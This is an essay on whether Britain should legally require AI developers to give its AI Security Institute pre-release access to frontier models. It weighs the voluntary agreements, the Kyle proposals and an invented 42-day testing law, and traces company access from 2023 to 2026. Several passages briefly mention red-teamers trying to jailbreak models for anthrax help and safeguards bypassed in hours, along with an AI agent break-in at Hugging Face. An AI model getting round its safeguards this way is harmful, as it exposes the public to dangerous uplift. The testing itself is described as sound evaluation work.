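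Google DeepMind was the only company to promise access to its models. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement lasts 36 months, so it should run until about the end of 2028. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of the Gemini model that follows England's national curriculum, automated laboratories, and early access to scientific tools for British researchers. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) said it had tested its most capable models with AISI since November 2023 and would now also share "proprietary models, data and ideas" for joint research.

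None of the three agreements mentions access before release. The Google DeepMind text comes closest, but it uses the word "priority", which was also open to wide interpretation in Sunak's announcement of June 2023. The wording of the promises made to Britain was therefore hardly firmer at the end of 2025 than it had been two and a half years earlier.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly answer that companies do more than they have formally agreed to. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article by the American think tank CEPA written after the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared frontier models with AISI for evaluation before deployment. If companies do this under vague agreements, ministers might reasonably care little about the wording.

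The commercial clauses are harder to defend. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the possibility that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools will favour it in policy decisions. The government's agreement with Google DeepMind has a conflict-of-interest clause, but it covers only future purchasing, not the awkwardness of testing a company's models for danger while planning to put them in schools.

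The same clause says that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for contracts. This is proper purchasing practice, but it means officials can't openly reward a company for handing over its models or punish one for withholding them. A defender could say that a wide relationship gives companies more to lose by being difficult with AISI, but the government gave up much of that advantage by agreeing to the clause.

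### Reynolds feared losing the models

Reynolds made the latest case for voluntary access on the BBC on 6 December 2026. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds did not want to make such testing a legal duty. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his warning about the danger if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He added that this was "not something any one country could pass in its own regard".

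Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported a milder version, with Reynolds saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Few supporters of a law think it is that easy. His stronger claim can't be literally true, because Parliament can pass a testing law, so he presumably meant that a British law would not restrain developers in the United States and China.

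That is a good argument against a British law to slow AI down, which Mills (2026) described as the target of his remarks in *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*. It is a weaker argument against compulsory testing, because a testing law could be useful without slowing the global race. Britain would still learn what a model could do before people in Britain started using it.

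"Access" also has two meanings in this dispute. Reynolds was talking about the models that British businesses, hospitals and security teams buy. Officials have a narrower worry, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. A company could easily keep selling to British customers, who bring in money, while giving AISI nothing until launch day. AISI losing early access seems much more likely than British customers losing the models, though it would do less damage to the economy.

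Behind these statements are four separate arguments, and they are not equally good.

### Rules written early go out of date

In the February 2024 paper the government warned that binding measures introduced too soon could "quickly become out of date". For example, ministers proposed in the same paper to decide which developers a future law would cover partly by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and partly by tests of dangerous abilities. Seven months later OpenAI released o1, a model that got better answers by calculating for longer after the user asked a question. A threshold based only on training compute would have missed that improvement.

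A law can also address the wrong danger. In 2023 politicians worried about what a chatbot might tell a terrorist, but by 2026 MPs were worrying about agents that broke into other people's computers. A duty to test models shortly before launch might have looked thorough in 2023, but it would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in.

On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called its premise that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how the technology works and how to reduce its risks (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). One can also accept Sunak's premise and still reject his conclusion, because a duty to let AISI examine a model doesn't require Parliament to know what AISI will find. If anything, this lack of knowledge is the reason to examine models. The details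 that date fastest, such as compute thresholds, can go in regulations that ministers update without a new Act. The government was already considering a similar approach when it proposed "dynamic thresholds".

Supporters of voluntary access reply that even a simple duty needs definitions. Parliament would have to decide who counts as a developer, whether a small update to an existing model makes it a new model, and what counts as a release, which the Bletchley statement left open. If it left these decisions to ministers, it would give them broad power over an industry without knowing how they would use it. Companies would arrange their launches around any definitions set in the Act.

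Delay can also make AI harder to regulate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand it, it is often too entrenched to change easily. Sunak's approach dealt with only half of this problem, because it funded research into AI's effects but included no plan for what to do once Britain had learned enough.

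The argument that Britain knows too little about AI to legislate was strongest in 2023 and has weakened every year since. Sunak gave this lack of understanding as his reason for waiting, and AISI exists to remedy it. A minister who still makes the argument in 2026 has to explain why three years of testing haven't taught Britain enough. Reynolds, to his credit, relied on a different argument.

### A tester learns more as a partner than as an enforcer

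A legal power can make a company hand over things that a lawyer can describe in advance, such as a model, test results or answers to a list of questions. Testers also want information that nobody would think to request. An engineer may suspect that a model behaves oddly in very long conversations, or know that a colleague added one of the filters in a hurry. She might well mention this to a fellow specialist, but would probably check with the legal department before telling an enforcer.

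The AI Security Institute (AISI) has set itself up to work with developers as a fellow specialist. It describes the evaluator as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers", and CEPA credits its recruits from Google DeepMind and other labs with helping to build trust. Companies also benefit from the testing, because a developer that hears about a weakness privately and early can fix it before anyone else finds it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to strengthen the companies' safeguards as well as to inform governments.

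Companies have a reason to bring models in early and without their filters if they regard testing as free help, but those that regard it as an inspection have a reason to wait until the last permitted day and bring the most polished version. On this view, a law would set a minimum level of access, and developers who now give more would cut back to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are eight frontier developers. Six voluntarily give AISI 80 per cent of the access it would like and two give none, whereas a law would get 50 per cent from all eight. Adding up the shares, the voluntary system provides more access, at 4.8 against 4.0. But it leaves two developers that nobody outside has examined, and companies that refuse testing may well be the ones that most need it. The voluntary system is therefore better if the aim is to learn as much as possible about AI, but the law is better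 if the aim is to avoid missing the one dangerous model.

People who want a law can also question whether legal powers make companies less open. The Bank of England's supervisors can legally require a bank to produce information, and they still learn a great deal from ordinary conversation, because both sides know that a formal demand could follow. The power may even make it easier for a bank's staff to be open, since their managers can't easily tell them to say nothing. Without such powers, AISI has a reason to hold back criticism, since a company it criticises could deny it access to the next model.

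Ministers could answer that a bank needs permission to operate in Britain and so can't refuse to deal with its supervisor, whereas a Californian AI company can decline to deal with AISI and carry on training models. That seems to me to describe the present law correctly, but ministers who said it would be conceding that enforcement would damage cooperation mainly because Britain lacks power over the companies, and not because testers and enforcers can never get along. Giving the powers to a separate regulator would not necessarily reassure the officials in the Guardian's report, because they were worried about that very arrangement.

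### Britain hosts few of the developers

The third argument is about bargaining power, since most frontier developers are beyond the reach of British courts. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it is an imperfect exception because the party to its 2025 agreement is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. Constantin reports that Reynolds said proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

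Losing the models could also make Britain less safe. Foreign criminals would keep whatever tools they had, while the British firms and agencies defending against them would have to use older ones. This concern is serious because, as Constantin also reports, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Liam Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain, wherever they build it. According to Mills, Byrne wants to coordinate those terms with the European Union and other mid-sized powers, so that a company that refused them would lose a much larger market. Britain alone is a large market for OpenAI, which in July 2025 called it one of its top three in the world for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models.

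A third-place ranking does not measure how much money is involved, and the top market may be several times larger than the third. A company that left would also lose only some of its sales, while Britain might lose tools that its businesses and civil service use every day. The 2025 agreements made this imbalance worse. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* criticised the OpenAI deal for this reason, and each new public service that runs on an American model makes a threat to withdraw that model more serious.

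So Britain has some bargaining power, though less than Byrne would like and more than Reynolds allows. How much it needs depends on what it asks for. A company might leave the British market to avoid a long ban on its best product, but it seems much less likely to leave to avoid giving an institute it already works with a few weeks' access to the model. Reynolds's argument assumes that companies would find this access intolerable if it were compulsory, although several of them already give it voluntarily. They might, particularly if they feared that other countries would copy Britain, but this is a prediction about how companies would behave and does not establish that Britain is in a weak position.

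### Firms cannot satisfy a different test in every country

Ten national governments and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley text on testing. If each of the eleven required two weeks to test every new model, and they took turns, a developer would wait 22 weeks to launch. Testing at the same time would shorten the delay, but the developer would need engineers to support eleven teams, and eleven sets of officials would have access to an unreleased model that spies and rivals would want to see. The tests might also conflict if one government wanted a model to refuse all questions about a virus and another wanted it to help vaccine researchers.

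Governments have tried to avoid this by cooperating. In the February 2024 paper, the UK government promised "appropriate levels of coherence" with other countries' rules, partly to limit barriers to trade, and listed testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, AISI and its American counterpart work towards best practice in measuring models and setting standards. In May 2026, Australia, which is still building its own institute, agreed to share information and testing practice with AISI, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This cooperation is easier while the methods are still informal, because each country can change its tests without amending a statute.

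But this shows only that countries should use the same test, not that the test should be optional. Britain can already approve some medicines based on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, and an AI law could likewise accept an equivalent test done elsewhere. AISI is probably better placed than most to write the common test, since it started early and, as The Star reports, other countries are beginning to treat it as a model.

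Mutual recognition requires each country to have a test that the other can accept. If Britain legislated before the United States had a compulsory test, American companies would have no equivalent to offer in place of the British one. The government therefore plans to seek international agreement first, through what it calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. This order is reasonable if the talks succeed, but if they fail, Britain will have waited without getting a common standard. Burnham seems aware of the risk, as Business Quarter reports that he has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations finish. Britain would then be acting alone, which his Business Secretary had just told the BBC no country could do.

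## The view that a short law should make the promises binding

Parliament could turn what a few companies have already promised into legal duties and leave AISI as a body that tests and advises. This would go further than relying on goodwill, but not as far as building a new regulator. It was Labour's plan before the 2024 election and for some months afterwards. Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary in July 2024, described the plan several times, but his accounts of what the law would do were not always the same.

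### What Kyle proposed

Kyle set out the idea in February 2024, while Labour was in opposition. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* quotes him as saying, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," so that companies "have to release all of the test data" and tell the government what they are testing for. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* lists two further duties from the same proposal. Companies would have to tell the government if they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability, and they would have to run safety tests with independent oversight.

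Under this version, officials would have received companies' test results but not the models themselves. A company that tested carelessly would have had little to hand over, and AISI would have had no right to rerun the tests. But the duty would have started unusually early, while the company was still planning the model.

In June, Kyle told London Tech Week that Labour would put AISI "on a statutory footing" and legislate "the standards that are already in the voluntary code", which he did not want to disrupt (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). The manifesto, published a day later, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" at the frontier, in a sentence that mentions neither testing nor AISI. In July, the government said in the King's Speech only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and Deniston and colleagues noted that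 neither the speech nor the official briefing notes explained what the legislation would contain.

Kyle was clearer at a Financial Times conference that November. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but that a bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would also make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Tech Monitor later described the planned bill as requiring companies to submit their models to AISI, so the planned duty had by then grown from sharing test data to sharing the model.

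In December Kyle assured MPs that developers would face no stricter conditions on testing once the code became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law, tech minister*). This is hard to reconcile with what the companies had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. An Act that copied those texts would have required companies to publish safety frameworks but given AISI no right to see a model. A law that secured access had to be stricter than the promises, and could match only what the more cooperative companies were doing in practice.

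The government's plans for AISI were no clearer. Ministers told a committee of MPs that they would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An Act could protect AISI from closure by a minister without giving it power over anyone else. In a February 2025 written statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers still promised "highly targeted legislation" that would build on Seoul, but they then postponed the bill and never published a draft.

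### Who has taken up the idea since

Some of the companies say they want a law. UKTN's *OpenAI ‘in favour’ of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) reports that Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of UK policy, told the 2024 Labour conference that the company was "in favour of legislation", including laws that reward safe practice. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for British rules limited to the few frontier developers. It made a similar case in Washington that month. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI which speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

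The American proposals are more detailed. They include "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which would require developers to test whether a model behaves as intended before releasing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is critical, noting that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list. Such a law would burden OpenAI less than a smaller competitor would be burdened. That is a fair reason to suspect the company's motives, but supporters of a short British law also want duties that the big developers already meet, because those are the least likely to drive anyone away.

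*Democratic governance of frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, more usefully criticises OpenAI's American plan for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, methods of measurement or who the assessors would be. Kyle's speeches left out much the same details.

Two Labour committee chairs have focused on how to make foreign companies comply. Chi Onwurah has suggested barring companies from selling models in Britain if their frontier systems have not been through AISI. Liam Byrne wants rules that Britain would share with Europe, India, Canada and Japan. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, that global guardrails against losing control of AI need the support of the United States and China. That is probably true of slowing or stopping development, but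 a rule about access is less ambitious, and a group of countries with enough paying customers could impose one without either government.

Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* makes the fullest recent argument for enforcing the Seoul commitments by law, with compulsory testing before release. If a model needs to resist attempts to trick it, the government can make one request to the few companies able to fix it, or thousands of requests to the businesses that use it. Ritchie also expects voluntary access to get worse as models get more dangerous. If AISI tells a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, an injured person could use the warning to sue for negligence. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not receive such warnings, and a legal duty to allow testing would take that decision away from the lawyer.

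### Which companies the law would cover

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by researchers at the Tony Blair Institute, Oxford and Cambridge, remains the most careful discussion of how to draft the bill. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. The paper recommends starting with well-resourced developers and exempting small ones, and it considers two ways to tell them apart.

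The first is training compute, which a common rule of thumb estimates as

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked. A British law would catch this model or miss it depending on which number Parliament borrowed.

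The other measure is training cost. A Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, set the threshold at $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, because more of them can afford to cross it, while a fixed cost threshold stops covering equally dangerous models. If training costs halved every year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million to reproduce after three years and be just as good at hacking. The Tony Blair Institute proposes a combination of measures that officials would update, with no numbers in the Act itself.

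The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a *UK ASI Security Bill* that defines coverage by what a system can do, listing abilities such as breaking into computer networks independently, manipulating people and acquiring money. This gets closer to the actual danger, but it can't determine which models to test, because nobody knows whether a model has these abilities until somebody has tested it. A short law would do better to select companies by how much they spend and cover each major model they make. It would miss a small developer that trained a cheap model to do one terrible thing, but no version of this bill handles that case well.

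### When the duty starts and what the company hands over

Kyle's first proposal would have applied from the planning stage, and most later ones would apply from shortly before public release. A company begins using the model internally between those two points. A duty that began at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Internal use is harder to regulate from London, however. A model used only inside a San Francisco office has no British customers, and AISI would learn of a breach only if someone told it. As a compromise, the law could require a company that wants to sell a model in Britain to show what tests it ran before its own staff used the model, and to report anything that went wrong. AISI would see this evidence only after internal use had begun, but the company would know from the start that it would have to produce it.

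The Tony Blair Institute accepts that some tests need deeper access than the ordinary interface gives, possibly including training data and weights. It also warns that if Britain demands too much, other countries may demand the same, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The sensible minimum is probably access to the model with and without its safeguards, running on the company's own computers, along with the company's test results.

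The drafters would also have to decide who controls how long testing lasts. If AISI can test until it is satisfied, it can block a launch by working slowly. A company could use up a fixed period by, for example, supplying a faulty version in the first week. Fixing the period but pausing it whenever access fails would largely solve both problems.

The same paper proposes letting Britain skip the test if another country that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had already done it. But most frontier developers are American, so if Britain accepted an American test of every American model, AISI could end up almost never using its legal right.

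### What happens after a bad result

The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to report on whether companies comply but not to enforce anything. It compares this with health data, where the National Data Guardian issues guidance and a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the enforcement powers. Until a regulator for frontier AI exists, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, although the institute worries that this would make enforcement political. ControlAI would instead turn AISI itself into the regulator.

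A law can delay a release without giving anyone the power to forbid it. If companies must give notice and then wait six weeks before releasing a model, the delay applies whether or not AISI finds anything. Nobody has to judge that a model is too dangerous, which makes the rule easier to apply and harder to challenge in court. The drawback is that the rule delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

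Penalties are the weakest part of the design. The Tony Blair Institute considered fines, criminal charges, and exclusion from government contracts or from national resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It thought fines had limited effect on companies but still wanted enforcement powers in the bill, partly to show that compliance mattered. Britain already claims the right to fine foreign internet companies under the Online Safety Act, by up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Such fines can be hard to collect. When Ofcom, the regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

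Onwurah's sales ban would avoid the problem of collecting a penalty, because the company would lose its British income directly. But it would also hurt British customers, and it would do little about open weights that people can download free from abroad.

### One release under a minimal law

Suppose Parliament passes an Act with these terms, all of them invented:

- It covers any company that has spent more than £100 million training a single model, and each major new model that the company offers in Britain.
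- The company must notify AISI 42 days before it first releases the model anywhere in the world.
- For 21 of those days, AISI can test the model with and without safeguards and read the company's own results, but it does not get the weights.
- AISI reports to the company and to ministers, and publishes a summary after release.
- Once the 42 days are over, nobody can stop the release.
- Ministers can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 10 per cent of its British revenue.

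Calder, an imaginary Californian developer, wants to release a model called Calder 5. On day 1 it sends AISI a notice with the planned launch date and a description of what is new. Access opens on day 8. AISI runs its automated tests in the first week while specialists in biology and hacking test the model by hand. On day 15 Calder supplies an improved version, and the testers have to repeat some of their work.

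By day 20 they have two findings. A particular style of question gets past the filters in about four hours, and the version without filters gives a novice real help with one difficult step in making a toxin. AISI tells Calder's engineers the same afternoon. Access ends on day 28, and AISI delivers its written report on day 33. Calder blocks the style of question but disputes the finding about the toxin, arguing that textbooks offer the same help. Ministers read both sides, but they can only phone the company. Calder 5 goes on sale on day 43, and two weeks later AISI publishes a summary that leaves out anything a poisoner could use.

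Most of this would be familiar to AISI's staff. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models and works with companies to assess safeguards and suggest improvements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the company cooperated, the phone calls, the repaired filter, the argument about the toxin and the launch on day 43 could all happen without an Act.

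Under the law, AISI would know six weeks ahead that a model was coming and could plan its staff's time. It would get the version without safeguards from every covered company, including those that had never offered it. It could also publish an unflattering summary without worrying that Calder would retaliate by withholding its next model.

The Act would make the biggest difference when a company refuses testing. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month. Under voluntary arrangements, AISI could only wait. Under the Act, a refusal would be a breach even if the White House had asked for it, and the company would have to choose between obeying UK law and doing what the White House asked.

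Whether the invented fine would influence that choice depends on how it compares with the cost of waiting. Suppose Calder earns £12 billion a year, including £600 million from Britain, and had planned to launch after four weeks. The six-week wait would cost it two weeks of extra sales worldwide, or £100 million at £50 million a week. The largest possible fine is £60 million, so Calder would save £40 million by ignoring the law, even if it paid the full fine. A fine of 10 per cent of worldwide revenue could reach £1.2 billion, far more than the cost of waiting.

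The words "anywhere in the world" matter just as much. If the duty applied only to a British launch, Calder could release the model in America on day 1 and in Britain on day 43. The cost of waiting would fall to about £5 million, since Britain accounts for a twentieth of its sales. Calder would be obeying the law, but AISI would be testing a model that criminals everywhere had already had for six weeks.

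### Too weak, or too risky

People who want tougher rules will point to day 33, when ministers know about the toxin but can't act. Ritchie, who wants a separate regulator as well as AISI, calls the institute a fire alarm and says Britain needs sprinklers and fire exits too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants, among other measures, a power to restrict or halt a release. The public seems to agree. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, reported by Tech Monitor, 88 per cent thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

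A short law could partly meet this objection. Parliament might let a minister extend the wait by, say, another 30 days when AISI reports a serious danger, and require the minister to explain the decision to MPs. That would pressure Calder to fix the model and give it time to do so. But it would not settle what to do if Calder still disagreed when the extension ended. And as the Tony Blair Institute pointed out, Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide unless other countries joined in.

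Reynolds worries instead that a law might make Britain lose access to the models. A short law is least likely to do this, but it also achieves little with companies that already cooperate. It would be useful mostly if companies stopped cooperating, so it is best judged as insurance against that.

Let q be the chance that a company withholds an important model in a given year without a law, h the share of those refusals that a law would prevent, and r the chance that the law itself causes a company to withhold one. Looking only at access, the law is worth having if

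qh > r

If q is 20 per cent and the law would prevent half the refusals, the law helps as long as r is below 10 per cent. The fine in the Calder example shows how h could be close to zero, and then even a small r would make the law a mistake. The formula also gives every loss the same weight, though a company that left Britain altogether would do far more damage than one that skipped a single test.

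Parliament could reduce r by passing the Act and letting ministers decide when its duties begin, perhaps once Byrne's other countries had adopted the same rules. Companies would know what was coming, and Britain would not have to go first. But ministers might never bring the duties into force. An Act that Parliament passed in 1928 to fix the date of Easter is still not in force.

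## How much access the companies gave, 2023 to August 2026

A law requiring access would add most if companies often withheld their models without one. In early 2024 AISI was apparently getting unreleased models from only one company, Google DeepMind. By the summer of 2026 it was also getting them from Anthropic and OpenAI, though sometimes with too little time to test them properly. Very little is public about access to other companies' models.

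Ministers usually give one total for testing before and after release, so official totals usually don't show how much early access companies gave. Only testing before release depends on the promises of 2023, because AISI doesn't need anybody's permission to test a model after release. It can pay for access like any other customer, or download the weights if the developer publishes them.

### The companies asked for faster and clearer tests

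In February 2024, three months after Bletchley, the Financial Times reported that several companies were unhappy with how the tests were going. According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, they included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They wanted AISI to work faster, and to tell them how long a test would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, noted that the newspaper's sources were people "familiar with the process".

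These questions were reasonable because a company preparing a launch needs to know whether to set aside three days or three months for testing, and whether a bad result will delay the product. The Bletchley statement specified neither.

In a reply quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, the government said officials would share findings "as appropriate" and would expect developers to deal with any risks before launch. It did not specify what would count as a risk. According to Digital Watch, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied that the companies had accepted government testing before release and that AISI was now carrying it out. Like Sunak, he described a firmer agreement than the written one. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with AISI, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

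The complaint is also mild evidence of cooperation, because a company has little reason to ask for faster tests unless it is taking part or expects to. In the same month, AISI announced that it had started testing models. It chose them by estimating how likely each was to have harmful abilities, based on things like training compute and how many people could use it. AISI did not say in the announcement which of them, if any, were unreleased.

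### Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given early access

On 19 April 2024 Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put his testing deal into practice. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarises the article. According to the article, Google DeepMind had let AISI test its Gemini model before release, but Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given it any unreleased models. Politico relied on unnamed people close to the matter and on interviews with executives at two of the companies.

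The case against Anthropic was the most specific. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that in March the company had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, did not dispute this. He told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it.

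Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and once Britain's deputy prime minister, said that AI companies could not meet separate demands in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. Engineers and lawyers could eventually solve the difficulty Clark described, but even a perfect process at AISI would not have met Clegg's objection, because he doubted that Meta should be dealing with a British tester at all.

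The newsletter went too far in concluding that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have "fallen through", partly because no company had committed in writing to hand over a model, and partly because "yet to" means different things for different companies. Anthropic had just launched a major model, and Meta launched Llama 3 the day before Politico's article appeared. Both could have given AISI a copy before release. OpenAI's next big release, GPT-4o, was still a few weeks away, so the article showed that OpenAI had no working arrangement with AISI yet, not that it had turned AISI down.

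The AI Security Institute (AISI) responded vaguely in public. In a May progress report, it claimed "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release. That claim is compatible with Politico's account, since a company can spend months discussing how to share a model without sharing one, but also with Politico having missed something. AISI could hardly correct the story in detail, because the best rebuttal would have been to name an unreleased model that it already had.

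### MPs asked for names and did not get them

On 17 April, MPs also asked Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, but she didn't confirm them. The committee still didn't know by the time it finished its report, which came out on 28 May, a few days after Sunak called a general election.

The MPs described AISI's reported trouble as a major concern "if accurate", and wrote that it would undermine the institute's mission "if true". Others left out these conditions. In *MPs on AI*, an article for a security industry magazine, Rowe stated as fact that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee had no independent evidence of this, so its report does not confirm Politico's, although people have sometimes cited it as confirmation.

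Greg Clark's demand that the next government name any company that refused got most of the attention. The committee also wanted the government to publish, for every model that AISI had tested before release:

- what kind of testing it did;
- a summary of the findings;
- any changes that the developer made as a result;
- any changes that the developer declined to make.

The last item, a list of rejected changes, would have been the most useful because it would show whether companies acted on AISI's advice after giving it access. A list of refusals would show only whether they gave access.

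The election brought in a Labour government, which did not answer the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report until 10 January 2025. Its reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), has the same title as the report. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers said that AISI was working with multiple developers but that they could not publish many of the details, which were commercially sensitive. Another law firm, Wiggin, highlighted the government's statement that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after release. Fourteen months after Bletchley, the government was therefore still negotiating at least some of the access that Sunak had announced there.

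Commercial sensitivity justifies keeping quiet about a model that is still in development. Once the model is on sale, it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that a company refused access, since naming the company would reveal nothing about its product. Disclosure would be embarrassing and might sour relations with AISI, but ministers did not give those as their reasons.

### Access improved in the second half of 2024

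AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024. They covered five models according to the committee, or four according to a later account from the AI Security Institute. AISI did not name the models, but all were already publicly available, so the results showed that it could run serious tests but not whether companies were giving it access before release. In the later account, AISI also mentioned "several pre-deployment tests", again without naming the models.

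The first well-documented case came a month later, in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that AISI had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its American counterpart. Two months earlier, Clark had called pre-release testing very difficult. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and said it had given both institutes early access to a research version.

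The two institutes then tested two models together before release. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October under the same name as the June model. The testers covered four areas:

- whether the model could help with biological work, including dangerous work;
- how good it was at hacking;
- how well it could write software and do AI research;
- how easily a user could get past its safeguards.

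The second was the full version of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They tested it in the first three areas but did not test its safeguards. They compared each new model with earlier ones, which helps to show whether a release makes a danger worse.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and said that they had worked with limited time and resources, and that longer testing might have changed their conclusions. They did not say how long they had. They also warned readers not to read the results as a judgement that either model was safe or fit for release. The reports came out on 19 November and 18 December, each after the model it covered had launched, so customers could not use them at launch to decide whether to wait. The companies could still have acted on anything the institutes told them privately.

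AISI rarely published results in such detail. Some time after it changed its name in February 2025, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had published performance tests on only these two models.

Cooperation picked up in the months after Labour's manifesto and the King's Speech of 2024, which fits the theory that companies give more access when a law looks likely. But American agreements may also explain the increase. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute access to major models before and after release. Once a company has prepared a model for one government's testers, letting in a second team that works closely with the first takes much less effort, so Clark's engineers may have solved the practical problem he described. The British record can't separate these explanations, because the threat of a law and the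 American agreements came within a few weeks of each other.

### The totals do not show how many tests came before release

Officials told Hersey, for *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024), that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024. They said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". AISI wanted to work with more companies, they said, and the promised legislation would make this easier. Ministers, however, later argued that a law might drive companies away.

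In answers republished by Parallel Parliament, Narayan gave MPs a new total of over 30 models tested in October 2025 and repeated the figure in April 2026, although companies had released many models in between. Either AISI had tested very few new ones or, more probably, ministers had not updated the number.

The total has other weaknesses. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing "before and after deployment" as a single activity. "Over 30" could therefore mean that AISI received 25 models early, which would make the voluntary system look strong, or that it received five early and bought access to the rest, which would make the system look weak. Nobody has explained what counts as one model either. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 might be one or two, and so might the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

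There is better evidence that the access became deeper. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described long-running work with AISI and the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the companies supplied documentation, internal tools and details of their safeguards as well as the models. OpenAI said that since May AISI had been trying to get past its safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5, which came out in August.

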